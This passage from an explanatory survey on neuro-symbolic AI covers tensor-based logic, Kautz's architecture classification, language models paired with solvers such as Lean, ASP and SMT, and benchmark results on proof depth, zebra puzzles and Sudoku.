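The definition "Bob likes the film exactly when he is friends with Alice and she likes it" has a table with eight entries, with a 1 for each of the four combinations that fit the definition and a 0 for the others. The friendship and Alice's opinion each have a table with two entries, one for false and one for true. If both facts are certain, both tables are (0, 1). Contracting everything except Bob's opinion then gives (0, 1), so it follows logically that Bob likes the film. If the facts have probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, their tables are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7), and the same contraction gives (0.44, 0.56). The same operation therefore performs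 both logical deduction and weighted model counting.

The matrix products in TensorLog and in an ordinary neural layer are contractions too, and Tensor Logic is based on a similar idea. Goessmann and colleagues also build mixed models in which one set of tables computes whether each formula holds and another assigns a number to the result. A formula is a strict rule if it gets 0 when broken and 1 when satisfied, but a preference if those values are 1 and 9, like the weighted friendship rule in Markov logic.

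The survey defines its tensorised family by the use of tensor operations, but this formalism can express almost any reasoner as tensor operations. The definition therefore excludes few reasoners unless it also specifies where the rules are and whether people can still access them. Systems that share a notation can also differ in speed. Contraction is hard in general, and Goessmann and colleagues rely on message passing, which breaks a large contraction into smaller ones where the structure allows it.

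### Kautz's classification

Henry Kautz's classification describes which part of a system calls the other. In "Symbolic[Neuro]", a symbolic program calls a network. *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, in which a tree search explores Go moves and a network evaluates the positions. In "Neuro[Symbolic]", a network calls a reasoner, as when a warehouse robot follows learned routes but calls a path-finding program for a detour around an obstacle. In "Neuro | Symbolic", the two parts pass results back and forth until the results stop changing. Other types cover compiled systems and networks with symbolic inputs and outputs.

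All three arrangements would probably count as composite in the survey, so Kautz's scheme distinguishes them more finely. It gives more detail about what runs when the system answers, but less about whether anyone can change the rules.

Bougzime and colleagues used an extended version of this scheme to score architectures on criteria such as generalisation, reasoning, transferability and interpretability. In their original conference paper, "Neuro → Symbolic ← Neuro", in which networks work together through a symbolic part, scored highest on every criterion. In the longer journal version, they call it only "particularly well balanced" and warn against reading the comparison as a definitive empirical ranking. The more cautious wording is right, because they based the scores on qualitative judgements of the literature and nobody ran the architectures on a shared task.

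### "Monolithic" language models

In research on language models, "monolithic" usually means that a model answers alone, without tools. Nobody has compiled logic into such a model or assigned its neurons to rules, so whatever ability it has to reason comes from training. Evidence about these models therefore does not apply to KBANN or TensorLog. Manhaeve and colleagues use the word in yet another sense, for software that bundles model specification, data handling and training into one package.

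*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models alone with "compositional" systems that add symbolic or probabilistic reasoning. On complex reasoning, mathematics and question answering, the compositional systems were consistently more accurate than language models of similar size, and small ones matched or beat much larger commercial models. These results support adding a reasoner to a language model, but they don't show that composite systems beat networks with compiled rules. Some of the compositional systems were also designed for particular kinds of task, so the reasoner may not account for the whole difference.

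*REASON* mainly proposes a computer chip, and its measurements show why one might be useful. In six neuro-symbolic systems, symbolic and probabilistic work took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, this work accounted for 64% of the time but only 19% of the arithmetic operations, because graphics processors handle irregular searches badly. In LINC, a system for logical questions, switching to a smaller language model raised the symbolic share of running time from 35% to 66%.

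### Models that call a checker or a solver

AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with Lean, a programming language for mathematics that can check proofs. The network proposes a proof step in Lean, which either rejects it or accepts it and returns whatever remains to be proved. A search tries different steps until nothing remains. The network also learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.

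The three questions describe AlphaProof well. The rules of inference are in Lean, the network and Lean both run when the system answers, and in principle developers could attach a different checker, although the network would have to learn its language. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof as an example of neural generation and symbolic verification complementing each other. AlphaProof's network has to find the proof, and Lean guarantees that it is valid, whereas in DeepProbLog the reasoner derives the answer. Neither part of AlphaProof guarantees that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

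A system can also use a solver only during training. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes SPRING, a method in which a solver checks a language model's individual deductions and the model receives a larger reward for a valid step that adds new information. If the trained model then answers without the solver, the result resembles direct supervision.

For puzzles, the language model usually translates the text into formal constraints, and the solver finds the answer. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) do this for zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet, drink and so on. Suppose there are three houses and one clue is that the cat's owner lives directly to the left of the tea drinker. The translation gives the solver two options for this clue: cat in house 1 and tea in house 2, or cat in house 2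 and tea in house 3. The solver must choose exactly one option for every clue so that the choices don't contradict each other.

A proper zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, which makes some translation errors detectable. If the solver finds no solution, the model has made some clue too strict, and if it finds several, a clue is too loose. The system then sends the result back to the model, which revises the translation. But if a wrong translation has exactly one solution, the system returns that solution as the answer.

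### Longer proofs

The clearest recent test of proof depth is in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026). The paper tests whether eight language models can tell if a statement is provable from a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each predicate had only one rule, so the models never had to choose between rules. Half the statements were provable, so guessing would score 50%.

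All the models did well on short proofs, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, the best of them, stayed accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter answered even the largest questions correctly in half a second.

Deeper proofs also came with longer programs, up to about 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To separate the effect of depth from that of length, the researchers tested four open models on programs that all had about 2,600 tokens. Accuracy still fell, from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99% at depth 0 on short programs, so both length and depth affect accuracy.

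Several models increasingly answered "not provable" as the proofs grew. This answer was often right for the wrong reason. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but it identified the missing fact in its reasoning summaries for only 34 of them. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the newest models, so the depth at which accuracy collapses has probably changed.

### Larger puzzles

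Skaisgiris and colleagues varied the size of their zebra puzzles. The table gives the percentage that Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, solved alone and with the solver and its feedback:

| Possible ways to fill in the grid | Model alone | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Up to a million | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| Up to 10<sup>10</sup> | 55.0 | 92.5 |
| Up to 10<sup>18</sup> | 6.5 | 88.5 |
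| Up to 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.8 | 52.1 |
| Up to 10<sup>50</sup> | 0.0 | 38.8 |

The solver makes little difference on the easiest puzzles but is essential on the harder ones. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 84.75% of the puzzles in the two largest groups with the solver and none without it.

Limits on output length exaggerate the contrast, however. When gpt-oss-20b worked alone on the largest puzzles, it always reached its limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer. The limit also affects the model's results with a solver. Together they solved 33.5% of the puzzles with up to 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities when limited to about 4,000 tokens, but 94.2% of the next, harder group when the limit was about 30,000.

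In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had language models write answer set programs and revise them using the solver's output. On 12 × 12 logic grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none alone and all of them with the solver, using about 25,000 tokens either way. Most of the gain in accuracy across all tasks and five models came from revision. Average accuracy was 51.3% for the models alone, 54.6% with a solver but no revisions, and 78.0% with a solver and revisions.

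Revision cut syntax errors from 360 to 18 for the four stronger models, but the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127. The models also had to decide when to accept a result. Of the answers they accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3, the weakest model. The solver guarantees only that an answer follows from the program, so an error in translating the problem can make the answer wrong, as a misread digit can in NeurASP.

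Ishay and Lee also replaced the reasoner without retraining any language model. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which handles ordinary logic and arithmetic, did somewhat better than answer set programming on grids when neither had a reference guide. But on a test of rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins", SMT scored 35.8% and answer set programming scored 92.9%, while guessing would have scored 33.3%. SMT has no direct way to assume something until there is evidence against it. A solver does not always help. On one test of conflicting rules with stated priorities, the models averaged 84.7% alone and 82.4% with answer set programming.

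### Sudoku scores and their age

Sudoku-Bench is a collection of Sudoku variants with unusual extra rules. When Seely (2025) introduced it, the best language models solved fewer than 15% of its puzzles unaided. In Ishay and Lee's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10.3% alone and 74.7% with a solver. Kong and colleagues cite 33% for GPT-5 without a solver. These scores are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what current models can do.

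Such scores go out of date quickly. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which covers 51 models and 20 kinds of puzzle, models from before late 2024 solved almost nothing and o3 solved 3% in early 2025. Scores rose sharply from November 2025. That rise is a good reason not to treat the 33% on Sudoku-Bench as a ceiling, although it was measured on a different benchmark.

Symbolic tools still help some newer models. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) tests models including the GPT-5.6 family on finding a logical formula that fits a set of examples. Trying the solver Z3 before the paper's own method, which combines a language model with symbolic search, raised the share of valid formulas by 2.2 to 11.5 percentage points and cut calls to the language model by 8% to 47%. Z3 and the paper's method each solved some cases that the other missed.

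*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller et al., 2026) describes a Sudoku solver that is also hard to classify as monolithic or composite. The program records which digits are still possible in each cell. A small transformer gives each candidate digit a confidence, and the program deletes those below about 0.1. If a cell could be 3, 5 or 8, with confidences of 0.97, 0.04 and 0.60, the program deletes the 5. If the puzzle is still unfinished after a round of deletions, the program fills in one undecided cell with the network's best guess and continues. If the network detects a contradiction, the program starts again from the original puzzle.

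After training on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with the ordinary rules, the system solved 99.999% of the set's 422,786 test puzzles. In 1.27 million attempts, it gave four wrong answers and otherwise answered correctly or gave no answer. The search is symbolic, but the network learned the rules of Sudoku from solved boards, so a new rule would require retraining. The survey's categories assume instead that people supply the logic.

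It also comes close to meeting Kong and colleagues' challenge to find a network that breaks the rules on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles. However, its training and test puzzles come from the same benchmark, and Kong and colleagues might not count a network with a symbolic search around it as purely neural.

### Symbolic structure that nobody built in

A language model without tools may still contain something like symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether its internal vectors follow a formula that pairs each element of an expression, called a filler, with its position, called a role:

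$$E=W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Bigr)+b$$

The vectors $f_i$ and $r_i$ stand for the fillers and roles, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. $W$ then stretches and rotates the result, and $b$ shifts it.

The roles are needed because simply adding the vectors for 4 and 7 would give the same result for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Suppose each number stands for itself, and the left and right positions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then 4 − 7 becomes 4 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (4, 7), and 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4).

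McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's vectors, then replaced the vectors with the formula's output. The network mostly behaved the same way. They found such structure in seven language models and studied one, gpt-oss-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also use the formula to change a model's behavior. When they moved "clever" from one position to another in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

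This differs from compiling rules into a network. KBANN's designers set the weights to match a given rule, while McCoy and colleagues look for a description that fits a network already trained. Their work is closer to rule extraction, and the match is approximate. The formula also describes how a network represents a statement, not how it draws conclusions. A model may represent "if P, then Q" with P and Q in the right places and still make mistakes when it has to chain twenty such statements. Editing the vector changes only how the model treats that one input, whereas changing a line in a logic program changes every later answer that depends on it.
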